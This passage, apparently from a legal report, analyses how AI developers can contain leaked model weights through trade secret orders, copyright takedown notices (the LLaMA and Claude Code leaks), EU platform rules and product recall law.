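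Courts have used this power sparingly. IPWatchdog's *Ex Parte Seizures Five Years After the Enactment of the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2021) found that judges often refused because an ordinary order would be enough. In a 2016 case, a Florida court declined to order seizure of a defendant's personal laptop. Fish & Richardson's *IP Law Essentials* describes the best-known exception, *Mission Capital v. Romaka*, in which the court ordered seizure after the defendant had avoided service of an earlier order five times, missed a hearing and lied about deleting the data.

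A developer would have a better argument for seizing leaked weights than for seizing most trade secrets, because a defendant with a few hours' warning could copy the file to another country. But the developer must know where the file is, and a seizure removes only the copies on the seized machines. A court also cannot order seizure from an innocent buyer or hosting site, because neither has used improper means.

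### Recall and destruction under the European directive

The European directive lists its final remedies in more detail than the American statute does. Courts in EU countries must be able to order these remedies against anyone they find has unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed a trade secret.

| Order | Defend Trade Secrets Act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Modification | Possible as an affirmative action to protect the secret | Removing whatever makes the goods infringing |
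| Withdrawal | A ban on disclosure or use | A ban on disclosure or use, and on marketing infringing goods |
| Recall | No express power | Recall of infringing goods from the market |
| Deletion | Possible as an affirmative action to protect the secret | Destruction of electronic files that contain or embody the secret |

In Europe, the infringer normally pays for a recall or destruction. Deletion is the easiest of these orders to apply to weights because the directive expressly includes electronic files, so a court can order the infringer to erase a weights file without first deciding whether it counts as goods.

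Recall depends on whether model weights count as goods. The directive defines infringing goods as goods whose design, characteristics, functioning, production process or marketing "significantly benefits" from the misused secret, but it does not define goods. A robot sold with stolen weights plainly qualifies, and a court could order its maker to recall it or replace the weights. A downloadable file is a more doubtful case. It can be offered, stored and sold much like a physical product, but the recitals (the explanatory passages before the directive's articles) describe imports, warehouses and surplus goods given to charity, which suggests physical goods.

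A service that gives people access to a stolen model over the internet probably doesn't count as goods. The recitals mention using a secret "for the provision of services" when discussing bans on use, and discuss recall in connection with goods. This matters little if the service's operator is the infringer, because a court can forbid the operator to use the weights and order it to destroy the file, and its customers have no copies to return.

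The "significantly benefits" test is useful against altered copies, because a version fine-tuned from stolen weights will normally keep much of the original's ability. The test may even cover a product built on a separate model, rather than on a copy, if the infringer used the stolen model to generate training examples for the separate one. The production process would then have benefited from the theft.

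A recall still relies on the infringer to contact its customers. To get an order against a customer, the developer would generally have to show that the customer itself acquired or used the trade secret unlawfully. A recall order against the seller of a popular file might therefore retrieve very little.

Before trial, a court can temporarily ban use or disclosure and seize suspected infringing goods. The developer must provide enough evidence that it holds a trade secret and that someone has obtained or is using it unlawfully, or is about to. The developer must then start a full case by the court's deadline or, if the court sets none, within 20 working days or 31 calendar days, whichever is longer.

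The directive also protects people who acquired a secret innocently. A company might build a product on weights it reasonably thought its supplier could sell, and learn of the theft only when the developer writes to it. The court can let the company pay compensation instead of obeying an order if the order would cause it disproportionate harm and money would reasonably satisfy the developer. The recitals add that unlawful use should not continue where it is likely to harm consumers, which would help a developer get an order instead of compensation if the stolen model is unsafe.

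### How quickly publication destroys a secret

In 1999 a program called DeCSS appeared on the internet. It broke the scrambling that film companies used to stop people copying DVDs. The companies' licensing body, DVD CCA, argued that DeCSS contained its trade secrets and sued the operators of every infringing site it could identify, including a programmer named Andrew Bunner. The California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association, Inc. v. Bunner* (2004) describes how the program spread.

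The machine-readable version of DeCSS appeared on 6 October 1999 and the readable source code about three weeks later. In November, lawyers for the film industry sent 66 letters demanding that sites remove the program or links to it, and about 25 of the sites came down. When DVD CCA sued on 27 December, it had counted at least 118 web pages in 11 American states and 11 countries that had displayed or linked to DeCSS, and about 93 were still doing so. Programmers responded to the lawsuit by spreading the code further. They handed out disks at the courthouse, printed parts of the code on T-shirts and held contests for ideas on how to distribute it.

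The trial judge nevertheless ordered the defendants to stop posting the program until trial. He feared that refusing would encourage thieves to publish stolen secrets as fast and as widely as possible. The appeal court reversed the order in 2004. DVD CCA had no evidence of when Bunner posted DeCSS, or that the information was still secret when he did. By the time DVD CCA went to court, everyone interested in the program could get it, so an order against one more posting would not have kept anything secret.

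Under *Bunner*, a secret may survive an online posting that is obscure, brief or otherwise limited, because the people who could profit from the information may never see it. The ruling concerned only a temporary order and rested on a thin record, and the judges stressed that a trial might have produced a different answer. It is still strong evidence that a secret is hard to protect after wide copying, because the film industry's lawyers had begun sending letters within a month of the first posting.

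In *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma* (1995), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia had found a secret lost much sooner. Arnaldo Lerma, a former member of the Church of Scientology, posted church training documents online on 31 July and 1 August 1995, and the court ordered him to stop on 11 August. The judge considered those ten days long enough to end the documents' secrecy, because millions of people could potentially have read them in that time. The documents had also been in an open court file for 28 months, so the case does not establish a ten-day rule.

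Copyright would have survived that publication. The seizure order in *Lerma* covered copies of copyrighted works, and the judge accepted that an owner keeps its copyright when a document is publicly available. The *Washington Post* defeated the copyright claim against it because it had quoted only 46 words in a news story. A developer with no copyright in its weights cannot bring a copyright claim when they stop being secret.

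Rowe (2007) proposed that courts decide whether a secret survives being posted online by looking at how fast the holder acted, how widely the information spread, and whether the recipient had reason to know it was a trade secret. The secrecy of model weights might be easier to defend on the second factor than that of DeCSS, because a file of several hundred gigabytes is harder to spread and few people own machines that can run it. But competitors and foreign laboratories can download it, and those are the parties the developer wanted to keep it from.

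A court would probably reject an argument that published weights remain secret if every public copy comes from a theft. The argument relies on the American definition, under which a trade secret must not be readily discoverable by others "through proper means". But the definition separately requires that the relevant people do not generally know the information, and the argument does not satisfy that requirement. The judges in *Bunner* also thought trade secret law should not make the general public liable for repeating information whose dubious origin everyone has heard about.

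### The thief and the person who downloads later

Someone who steals a trade secret remains liable for that wrong after the secret is published. The court in *Bunner* discussed *Underwater Storage v. United States Rubber* (1966), in which a company had used a rival's secrets in work for the Navy and published them afterwards. An appeals court held that the rival could still claim damages, even though others might now be free to copy the secrets. The *Bunner* court also quoted a standard legal text under which a court could take away any head start the thief had gained. A company that secretly used stolen weights for a year before they leaked publicly might therefore be ordered to stop using them for a time.

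The Defend Trade Secrets Act makes it unlawful to acquire a secret with reason to know that someone else took it improperly. In *Lerma* the judge wrote that someone who merely downloads information from the internet cannot be liable, because downloading involves no misconduct, but that statement applied Virginia law two decades before the Act and is too broad as a guide to it. If a theft has been widely reported and the weights are still available only on an obscure forum, a person who downloads them there may well be liable. Once the file has spread widely, a person who downloads it is probably not liable, because there is no longer a secret to acquire. Someone who downloads early without any reason to suspect a theft is not liable for doing so, but later use or disclosure could be unlawful if the person learns of the theft while the weights are still secret.

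The European Union's directive makes a similar distinction in its rules for lifting bans on using a secret or selling infringing goods. A person under such a ban can ask the court to lift it once the information is no longer secret, unless they were directly or indirectly responsible for the loss of secrecy. A start-up that bought stolen weights and kept them to itself can therefore have the ban lifted if somebody else publishes them, but a thief who posts the weights online cannot.

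This provision does not mention recall or destruction. A start-up ordered to erase its copy would therefore not be entitled to have the order lifted on this ground, although a court deciding whether to make such an order would have to consider whether erasing one copy of a public file was proportionate. All temporary measures, including seizures, end on request if someone other than the respondent caused the loss of secrecy. None of these orders could bind a person who first obtained the weights after they became generally accessible, because that person never acquired a trade secret.

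### Proving that a company took or used a secret

xAI's suit against OpenAI shows how hard it can be to connect a theft to a company that may have benefited. xAI sued in September 2025, alleging that engineers leaving for OpenAI had taken its source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) reports that she concluded xAI had sued the wrong party, even if the employees' thefts were significant. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI then asked for six months to investigate, and that she refused because it should have investigated before suing.

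The judge dismissed xAI's revised complaint in June, this time for good. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced an engineer named Xuechen Li to reveal secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) summarises the ruling as saying that asking a new employee about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. A developer whose weights turn up on an employee's laptop would therefore need further evidence to hold the new employer liable.

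xAI had done better against Li himself. Beck Reed Riden report that it obtained a temporary order in September 2025 requiring him to hand over devices and accounts and to identify every place where its information might be stored. He could not take a job at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its confidential information. OpenAI then withdrew its job offer, which left xAI with little basis for arguing that OpenAI had used anything Li took.

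This order is close to what a developer would want after a leak, but it referred to confidential information and did not name weights. The secrets that xAI later listed in its case against OpenAI were mainly source code, model architecture, training methods and data centre designs. An order about weights would also have to specify whether it covered fine-tuned versions.

Li's case also showed that a person who knows where every copy is may be able to refuse to tell the developer. The FBI had searched Li's home the day before xAI sued. He argued that telling xAI where its data was would help prosecutors, and he invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Judge Lin required him to attend questioning but allowed him to invoke that right in response to individual questions.

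Courts can infer use of a trade secret from circumstantial evidence. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a company founded by a rival's former chief executive demonstrated advanced self-driving features ten weeks after a key employee left that rival. An expert thought the company could not have developed them independently so fast, and the court granted an injunction. In another case, the evidence was that a competitor's software contained the same odd bugs as the original.

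Copied weights should be easier to recognise than copied ideas, because the defendant's file would match the developer's number for number. An unaltered copy running behind a hosted service might also make the same unusual mistakes as the developer's model. But the developer may need a court order to see the file, and to get one it must first make a plausible case without having seen it. Fine-tuning the copy would make both the weights and the mistakes harder to match.

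Apple's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI is about consumer hardware (JURIST, *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit*, 2026), but it shows what agreements and court orders are possible when both sides are identifiable companies. In October, OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continued (Mendes, *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*, 2026). It also agreed to collect forensic images, or exact copies, of 14 employees' devices (Levytam, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, 2026). The judge said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction barring use of the secrets (Claims Journal, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026). Later that month, he ordered OpenAI to disclose more about employees' devices and its recruitment (AppleInsider, *Judge grants yet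 more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information*, 2026). When an anonymous person shares weights online, there is no comparable set of devices to examine.

### Prosecution and government injunctions

Stealing a trade secret can also be a federal crime. Under the provisions reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, an individual faces up to ten years in prison, or 15 if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government. The crime includes knowingly receiving or possessing a stolen secret. In an ordinary theft case, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant meant someone other than the owner to benefit economically from the secret, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2016) notes that these requirements should protect people who acquire a secret innocently. They could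 also make it harder to prosecute someone who releases weights on principle, although rivals might well profit from the release. After a conviction, a court can order forfeiture and destruction.

The Attorney General can ask a civil court for an injunction against violations of the same chapter of federal law without waiting for a conviction or for the developer to sue. *1138. Civil Proceedings*, archived guidance from the U.S. Department of Justice, recommends doing so to prevent further disclosure during a criminal investigation, or where the conduct does not justify prosecution. This power could help when a developer is unwilling to act, but the government would still have to show that the weights were a trade secret. It could not get an injunction against someone who downloaded them only after they had become public knowledge.

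## Takedown notices to hosting sites

Weights can spread in hours, and a lawsuit takes days at best. A developer can move faster by sending a takedown notice to the sites that store copies, because a notice does not need a judge's approval. The main American procedure for these notices comes from section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), which deals only with copyright.

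### Notice and counter-notice

A site that stores an infringing file for a user can owe the copyright owner damages. The *DMCA Takedown Policy* of GitHub, the largest site for sharing software code, puts the risk at up to $150,000 for a single claim. Section 512 removes that risk if the site takes the material down promptly after receiving a proper notice. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls this a "grand bargain" between the creative industries and internet companies, and notes that hosts do not have to look for infringement themselves. A host that ignores a notice breaks no law by doing so, but it loses this protection if the owner sues.

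Only the copyright owner, or someone acting for the owner, may send a notice. According to Freire (2026), in *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright*, the sender must identify the copyrighted work and the location of the infringing material, state a good-faith belief that nobody authorised the use, and confirm that the notice is accurate. The statute, as reproduced in a Saylor Academy online course, applies the penalty of perjury only to the sender's claim to act for the owner of a right. The standard form in GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* also requires the sender to swear that all the information is accurate.

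GitHub checks that a takedown notice is complete but does little to verify the sender's sworn claims, leaving the two sides to settle whether the material infringes. If the sender alleges that a whole repository (a project's folder of files) infringes, GitHub disables it without first giving the user time to make changes. If the allegation covers only some files, the user has about one business day to change or delete them.

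The user can reply with a counter-notice, swearing that they believe in good faith that the removal was a mistake. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, the user must also give a name and address and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The host must then restore the material after ten to fourteen business days, unless the owner has sued the user by then.

Anyone who knowingly makes a materially false claim in a notice is liable for the damage it causes. Because the sender must know the claim is false, most careless senders are not liable. In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015), which concerned a home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song, a federal appeals court held that a sender must consider whether the use is lawful but is not liable for an honest mistake about it.

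### A notice about weights that have no copyright

If copyright does not protect weights, a host could safely ignore a takedown notice about them, because there would be no infringement to sue over. But no American court has settled the question, and the host has little reason to keep the file when doing so might prove expensive. Removing it costs the host almost nothing, because Section 512 shields the host from its own user's claims if it acts in good faith and follows the counter-notice procedure.

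The developer takes only a modest risk by sending a notice. While the law is unsettled, it can honestly believe that its weights have copyright, so a court would be unlikely to call the notice a knowing misrepresentation. The risk would be greater if the developer's lawyers had advised it that the weights were unprotected.

The lack of copyright starts to matter when the uploader sends a counter-notice. The developer must then sue to keep the file offline, and The Innovation Attorney (2026), in *The Claude Source Code Leak*, points out that the owner of an American work must register it with the Copyright Office before suing. The developer would have about two weeks to apply for registration of a work that may have no human author. If the Office refused, the developer could still sue, but it would have to ask the judge to disagree with the Office. An uploader who is willing to give a name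 and address can therefore force the developer to prove its copyright claim. Many people who post leaked weights presumably want to stay anonymous, so they cannot do this.

A developer may have a stronger claim over the code and documentation that usually accompany the weights, because copyright probably protects these files if people wrote them. But the uploader can get around a takedown notice about those files by posting the weights without them.

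Section 512 also lets a copyright owner, without filing a lawsuit, get a court clerk to issue a subpoena requiring a host to identify the uploader. A developer could use this to try to find out who holds its weights, but again it would have to claim a copyright.

### Meta and the LLaMA leak

Meta announced its LLaMA language model in February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers it approved. The full model was online within days, and two US senators complained about this in a letter (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023).

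On 20 March a contractor for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice about a repository called llama-dl. The contractor identified the copyrighted work as LLaMA and linked to Meta's announcement, but did not specify whether the claim concerned the weights, the code or both. It declared that it had reviewed a representative number of forks (other users' copies of the repository) and believed that all or most of them infringed to the same extent as the original. GitHub accepts that declaration for any network of more than 100 repositories, and it disabled all 403 in this one.

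The repository held a tool for downloading LLaMA, and the weights were stored elsewhere, so the removal did not take 403 copies of the weights offline. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarising a Business Insider article, reports that the user sent a counter-notice arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright, and that GitHub restored the tool. Meta appeared to have taken no further legal action by early 2024, passing up an opportunity to have a court decide whether LLaMA was protected by copyright. That does not amount to an admission that it wasn't, since by then the leak could not be undone and Meta had published the weights of a successor.

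Hugging Face responded to Meta more slowly than GitHub did. Meta asked Hugging Face to remove a Space, a page on which a user runs a demonstration of a model. In *Legal issue(s)*, a staff member, osanseviero, posted the complaint on the page, said that Hugging Face was investigating, and invited Meta and the page's owner to respond in public. A host is free to invite responses, but the longer it takes to act, the weaker its claim to have acted promptly.

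Meta has also written directly to people who alter its models. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* describes a notice Meta emailed to Heretic, a project whose software strips safeguards from models. Heretic removed its versions of Llama from every weight repository it controlled, although no court had considered whether Meta had any right to demand this.

### Anthropic and the Claude Code leak

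The largest takedown by an AI developer concerned source code (the instructions programmers write) rather than weights. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the code of its programming assistant, Claude Code (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). It had left a debugging file in a public release, and anyone who downloaded the release could use the file to reconstruct about 512,000 lines of code. The files did not contain the models themselves (Jenkins 2026, *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*).

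Ars Technica's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* reports that GitHub received one notice naming a repository and nearly 100 of its forks. Anthropic had also declared that it believed all or most of the forks were infringing, so GitHub disabled the entire network of about 8,100 repositories.

Many of the repositories GitHub disabled had nothing to do with the leak. The repository with the leaked code belonged to the same network as Anthropic's official Claude Code repository, which the company keeps public so that users can report bugs and suggest fixes. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes a developer who lost a fork in which he had only edited one of the tool's add-on instructions, and another whose fork held only examples and documentation. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, said the company had not intended this. Jenkins reports that within hours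 Anthropic narrowed its request to the original repository and 96 forks, and GitHub reinstated the others. About 1% of the disabled repositories stayed down. Reports that Anthropic removed 8,000 copies of its code use the earlier count, which includes the reinstated repositories.

Sending a takedown notice about something that infringes no copyright is illegal only if the sender knowingly misrepresents it, so an honest mistake doesn't break the law. One technology writer overstated the law by calling all such notices illegal. The developers who lost access for a few hours would probably have had no claim.

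GitHub had used the same rule a year before, when it disabled a network of 438 repositories after a notice from Anthropic (2025). Large networks also help explain GitHub's totals for 2025, which Jenkins gives as 2,661 notices and 47,288 affected repositories, or about 18 per notice. A developer trying to contain leaked weights would welcome the disabling of whole networks, but this practice comes from the host's policy. The statute does not require a host to extend a notice to copies that the sender has not located.

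Before GitHub acted, a Korean developer named Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's Codex, a rival coding tool, to rewrite the core of Claude Code in another programming language. Jin posted the result as Claw-Code. Slashdot, quoting the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the purpose was to keep the information available without risking a takedown. Claw-Code gained 100,000 stars (users' bookmarks) in a single day. It was still online in June with more than 193,000, according to ghtrends' *Treat the README warning as the product boundary* (2026), although its own page now described it as more of an exhibit than a working product.

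Whether Anthropic could have had Claw-Code removed is uncertain. Copyright covers translations, and Freire thinks a rewrite might infringe if it reproduced the original's creative structure, even if it shared no code. Copying only what the program does would not infringe. Programmers who want to avoid infringing use a clean room, in which one team studies the original and describes its functions, and a second team, which has never seen the original, writes the new version from that description. Jin did not have two teams. Anthropic would also have to show which parts of Claude Code had human authors, since AI had reportedly written about 90% of it. Freire expects the engineers' selection and arrangement of the AI's output to earn some protection.

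A developer would have a weaker copyright claim to weights than to code, because engineers can at least point to lines of code they wrote or rearranged. The closest equivalent of Jin's rewrite would be a model trained to imitate the leaked model's answers, and even a valid copyright in the weights might not cover that.

Some hosts also refuse to cooperate. The Innovation Attorney names Gitlawb, a decentralised code-sharing platform that kept a copy of the Claude Code source and said it would not remove the copy. LLaMA first spread through file-sharing networks, which have no central host that could receive a notice.

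### Why trade secret notices carry less weight

A developer whose weights have leaked may have a good trade secret claim but no copyright, so it might prefer to base its takedown notice on the trade secret. Congress has created no procedure for such notices. Section 512 covers only copyright, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not require a host to remove anything when it receives a notice.

The developer can still send the host a takedown notice, but it has little to threaten the host with. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents people from suing a website as the publisher of material that somebody else supplied. It makes an exception for intellectual property law, which is why hosts take copyright complaints seriously. That exception seems not to cover the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Wilson Sonsini's *Are Trade Secret Takedowns Real or a Myth?* cites a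 clause under which the Act does not count as an intellectual property law for the purposes of any other Act of Congress. In *Craft Beer Stellar v. Glassdoor* (2018), a Massachusetts federal court concluded that Section 230 therefore protects websites from claims under the Act.

State trade secret laws contain no such clause, and federal courts disagree about whether Section 230's exception for intellectual property law includes state law. The appeals court for California and other western states held in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007) that the exception covers only federal intellectual property law. A Nevada court followed that ruling in 2013 and dismissed a claim under Florida's trade secret law against a gambling message board. In a 2021 case about a newsreader's photograph, the appeals court in Philadelphia ruled that state laws can qualify. GitHub is based in San Francisco, so a developer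 that sued it there would probably lose on both the federal and the state claim.

Even if a developer wins a judgment against the person who uploaded a model, it may not be able to force the hosting site to remove it. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer had won a judgment against the author of a hostile review, with an order that the website Yelp remove the review. A divided California Supreme Court held that the order could not bind Yelp, which had not been a party to the case.

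Section 230 does not block federal criminal law, so a host that knowingly kept stolen weights for someone's commercial benefit could face prosecution. It also protects hosts only for content that others supply. A cloud company that ran a stolen model and sold access to it would itself be using the trade secret, and a court might well refuse to treat it as a mere publisher.

Hosts sometimes act on trade secret complaints anyway, particularly when a copyright claim accompanies them. On 1 December 2021 the game company Snail told Valve, which runs the online game shop Steam, that a rival's game contained stolen source code. Snail alleged both trade secret misappropriation and copyright infringement, and Valve removed the game. The rival sued to have the notice withdrawn, but in January 2022 a court refused to order this before trial, citing substantial evidence of copying. Because Snail made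 both claims, Valve might not have acted on the trade secret claim alone.

### European notices and official orders

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, covers hosts that serve users in the EU, wherever the host is based. Under Article 16, every host must let anyone report material they consider illegal, on copyright or any other grounds. The person must explain why they think it is illegal, give its exact location and confirm a good-faith belief that the report is accurate. They do not need to own the material, so a fraud victim, a charity or a rival company can send a notice.

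A European host loses its protection from liability if it knows that material is illegal and does not act promptly. A notice gives the host that knowledge only if a careful host could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination, so ignoring a notice does not automatically make the host liable. If the host removes the material, it must give the uploader its reasons, and the uploader can normally complain through the platform's own procedure or go to an independent dispute body. Platforms must also suspend people who frequently send plainly unfounded notices.

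Courts and public authorities can go further and order a host to act. Article 9 sets out what such an order must contain, including its legal basis, the reasons, the location of the material and a territorial scope no wider than necessary. The host must then tell the authority what it has done. The power to order a removal has to come from another European or national law. Article 10 sets similar rules for orders to hand over information about a user, which could help an authority trace someone who posted a model.

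An order can also cover copies that nobody has yet found. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), a case about insults to an Austrian politician, the EU's Court of Justice held that a court may require a host to remove posts identical to one it has found unlawful, whoever uploaded them. The order may also cover equivalent posts if the host can recognise them without making its own judgement. Exact copies of weights suit such an order because software can identify them by comparing short fingerprints computed from the files. But any change to a file changes its fingerprint, including the routine compression people use to fit a model onto a smaller computer. A host would have to make its own judgement to decide whether a fine-tuned version was equivalent, which the Court said it need not do.

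### When a model file is illegal content

Under the Digital Services Act, content is illegal if it breaks European law or the law of a member state, whatever the law's subject, either in itself or through its connection with some activity. Leaked weights can therefore count as illegal content while they remain a trade secret, because posting them is an unlawful disclosure. The host needs enough evidence to recognize the disclosure as unlawful, which might be a matching fingerprint and a public report of the theft. Once the weights have been copied so widely that they are no longer secret, a newcomer may be able to repost them lawfully.

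A model might also infringe other people's copyright if it had memorised their works closely enough to count as a copy. Mass Law Blog, writing about American takedown notices, says that owners of training material struggle to use them because they cannot identify where in an AI system their work is. With open weights, the copyright owner can at least give the file's address, but would still have to convince the host that the model contained the work. Few hosts could confirm that without examining the model in detail.

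A model stripped of its safeguards is harder to classify. It may readily write threats or fraudulent emails, which can be illegal, but that ability does not by itself make the file illegal. However, a 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise distributing programs designed or adapted mainly for hacking, if the distributor intends them for that use. A model that its uploader had fine-tuned for hacking and advertised to criminals could meet this test, but the same file from a security researcher testing defences probably would not. A few models, such as those made to produce sexual images of children, may be illegal even to possess, and a host needs no evidence of purpose before acting on these.

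A developer that has not produced the documents required by the EU AI Act has broken European law. The argument that the weights are illegal content because of their connection with that breach seems too broad. The duty belongs to the developer, and a stranger who reposts the file has not necessarily broken any duty of their own. A host could also hardly judge from a notice whether the developer's documents were adequate.

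### Hosts' own rules

A host can remove a lawful model that nobody owns, because it controls its own servers and uploaders agree to its terms. Hugging Face's content rules, for example, forbid several kinds of harmful material regardless of copyright status. In the United States, Section 230 protects hosts whether they remove material or leave it up. European law lets hosts set their own terms, but requires them to publish the restrictions, apply them fairly and give uploaders reasons for removals.

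In June 2022, Hugging Face restricted access to a model called GPT-4chan and then disabled downloads for everyone. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher who makes videos about AI, had made the model by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open-weight model, on more than three years of posts from an extremist section of the message board 4chan. He let GPT-4chan post thousands of messages there without telling users that a machine had written them, and he put its weights on Hugging Face. The site's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly criticised the experiment.

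No private rights holder could easily have forced Hugging Face to stop distributing GPT-4chan. EleutherAI, which made the underlying model, GPT-J, had released it under the irrevocable Apache licence. Kilcher had deliberately published his version, GPT-4chan, so it was not a trade secret, and he wanted it to stay online. Hugging Face could act without anyone else's permission, but only on its own site, and people who had already downloaded GPT-4chan kept their copies.

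## Product recall law and whether it reaches a downloadable model

A hosting site can remove a model only from its own servers. Product safety regulators can go further by ordering a company to repair, replace or refund goods already in people's homes. They can do this without holding a copyright or trade secret, regardless of who owns the goods. But recall laws may not cover model weights, because they apply to "products" or "articles", and legislators usually had physical objects in mind when they chose those words.

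### From a hazard report to a remedy

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees most household goods in the United States. Under 15 U.S.C. § 2064, a manufacturer, distributor or retailer must tell the CPSC immediately if it learns something that reasonably suggests a product has a seriously dangerous defect. The duty continues after the sale. Importers count as manufacturers, so the CPSC has someone to deal with even when the factory is abroad.

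Most companies then agree to a voluntary recall. If a company refuses, the CPSC can hold a hearing to decide whether the product presents a "substantial product hazard", which depends partly on how many defective products the company has distributed and how severe the risk is. If it finds such a hazard, the CPSC can order the manufacturer, or any distributor or retailer, to stop distributing the product, warn the public and write to everyone the company knows received it. It can also order a free repair, a replacement or a refund. The company must submit a plan for doing this, and the CPSC can change a plan that isn't working.

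Consumers have no duty to comply with a recall and may keep using the product. Even if the CPSC could recall a model, it could not make users delete their copies, and a refund would be worth nothing because the download was free.

A recall order affects businesses that have never dealt with the developer. Federal law forbids anyone to sell or distribute in commerce a product under such an order, and a separate provision forbids exporting it for sale. A company that reposted recalled weights could therefore break the law even if it had never accepted a licence.

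A hosting site might argue that it only stores files. The Consumer Product Safety Act exempts businesses that solely receive, hold or transport a product and never take title to it, one of the few places where ownership matters in this law. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected a similar argument from Amazon about goods that other sellers kept in its warehouses, and Amazon challenged the ruling in court. Hugging Face also displays models and helps people search for them, so it does more than store files.

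### Whether weights are a consumer product

The U.S. Code defines a consumer product as any "article", or part of one, that someone produces or distributes for sale to consumers or for their personal use. Distribution for personal use does not require a sale, so a download is not excluded merely because it is free. But the definition does not mention software, and it is doubtful that a file is an article.

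The closest appellate ruling weighs against the CPSC having authority over a downloadable model. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a company had sent digital models of teeth to the United States over the internet for making dental aligners. The appeals court held that the trade commission's power over imported "articles" covered only material things. *ClearCorrect* interpreted a tariff law, so it does not bind a court reading the Consumer Product Safety Act, but both laws use the word "article".

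A 1974 opinion by the CPSC's lawyers supports a wider reading. According to the law-firm article *Navigating the Definition of Consumer Product* (2019), the opinion resolves any doubts in favour of the agency's jurisdiction. The opinion now carries less weight, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges must interpret statutes without deferring to an agency's view.

CPSC staff have mostly considered software as part of a physical product. The agency's *Status Report to the Commission on the Internet of Things* warns that faults in a connected product's software updates or data could cause it to injure someone. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products*, a CPSC staff report that the commissioners had not reviewed or accepted, also discusses AI inside consumer products. A toy that gives children dangerous instructions is plainly a consumer product, and the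 CPSC could order its maker to replace the model inside it, but that order would not cover the same weights on a hosting site.

Even if weights were articles, the Act would still exclude things that consumers do not customarily buy or use, which probably rules out a model too large to run outside a data centre. A small model that people run on their laptops is a better candidate. The Act also defines a risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. A model that recommends a lethal dose of a medicine might present such a risk, but one that is dangerous because it writes convincing fraudulent emails does not.

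The agency might also lack the staff for a difficult test case. It regained a quorum only in September 2026, when a new commissioner took office (CPSC, *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze*, 2026). Former employees fear that more than a year of cuts has left it weaker than ever (Consumer Reports, *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken*, 2026).

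### Software for cars and medicine

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls of vehicles and their equipment, has taken a clearer position on software. In non-binding guidance, NHTSA (2016) stated that it considers software to be motor vehicle equipment. This includes the code and data used to operate computers, as well as updates that people install after buying the car. The weights of a driving model fit this description because they are data used to operate the car's computer.

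NHTSA can also establish a defect from a record of failures without explaining their cause, which suits neural networks because their faults are often hard to trace. The number of failures must be more than trivial, but they need not affect a large share of the products. If engineers know the cause of a hazard in software, NHTSA considers the software defective even before anything has gone wrong.

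A small company called Comma.ai came close to testing whether these powers extend to a free download. In October 2016 it was preparing to sell a $999 kit that would let some Honda and Acura cars partly drive themselves. NHTSA demanded information about the kit and warned that it could prohibit sales if it found a defect (Fortune, 2016). Comma.ai cancelled the product, and about five weeks later it published the software and hardware plans free on GitHub (Korosec, 2016, *This Famous iPhone Hacker Is Releasing His Self-Driving Software Into the Wild*). Within half a day, people were trying to adapt the code to other cars.

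Korosec thought one purpose of the release was to get around regulators. NHTSA declined to comment, so the episode did not settle whether someone who gives driving software away has the duties of an equipment manufacturer. The 2016 guidance gives NHTSA a reasonable argument that such a person does. The agency would have a much weaker argument against the developer of a general-purpose model that a hobbyist connected to a car.

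The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its definition of a device depends on what the product is for. Software that its maker intends to diagnose or treat disease can be a device without any hardware, although Congress excluded several kinds of software in 2016, including some tools that support doctors' decisions. A general-purpose model does not become a device merely because people ask it about their symptoms. If a company fine-tunes that model to find tumours in scans and offers it to hospitals, the fine-tuned version is probably a device, even if it is free.

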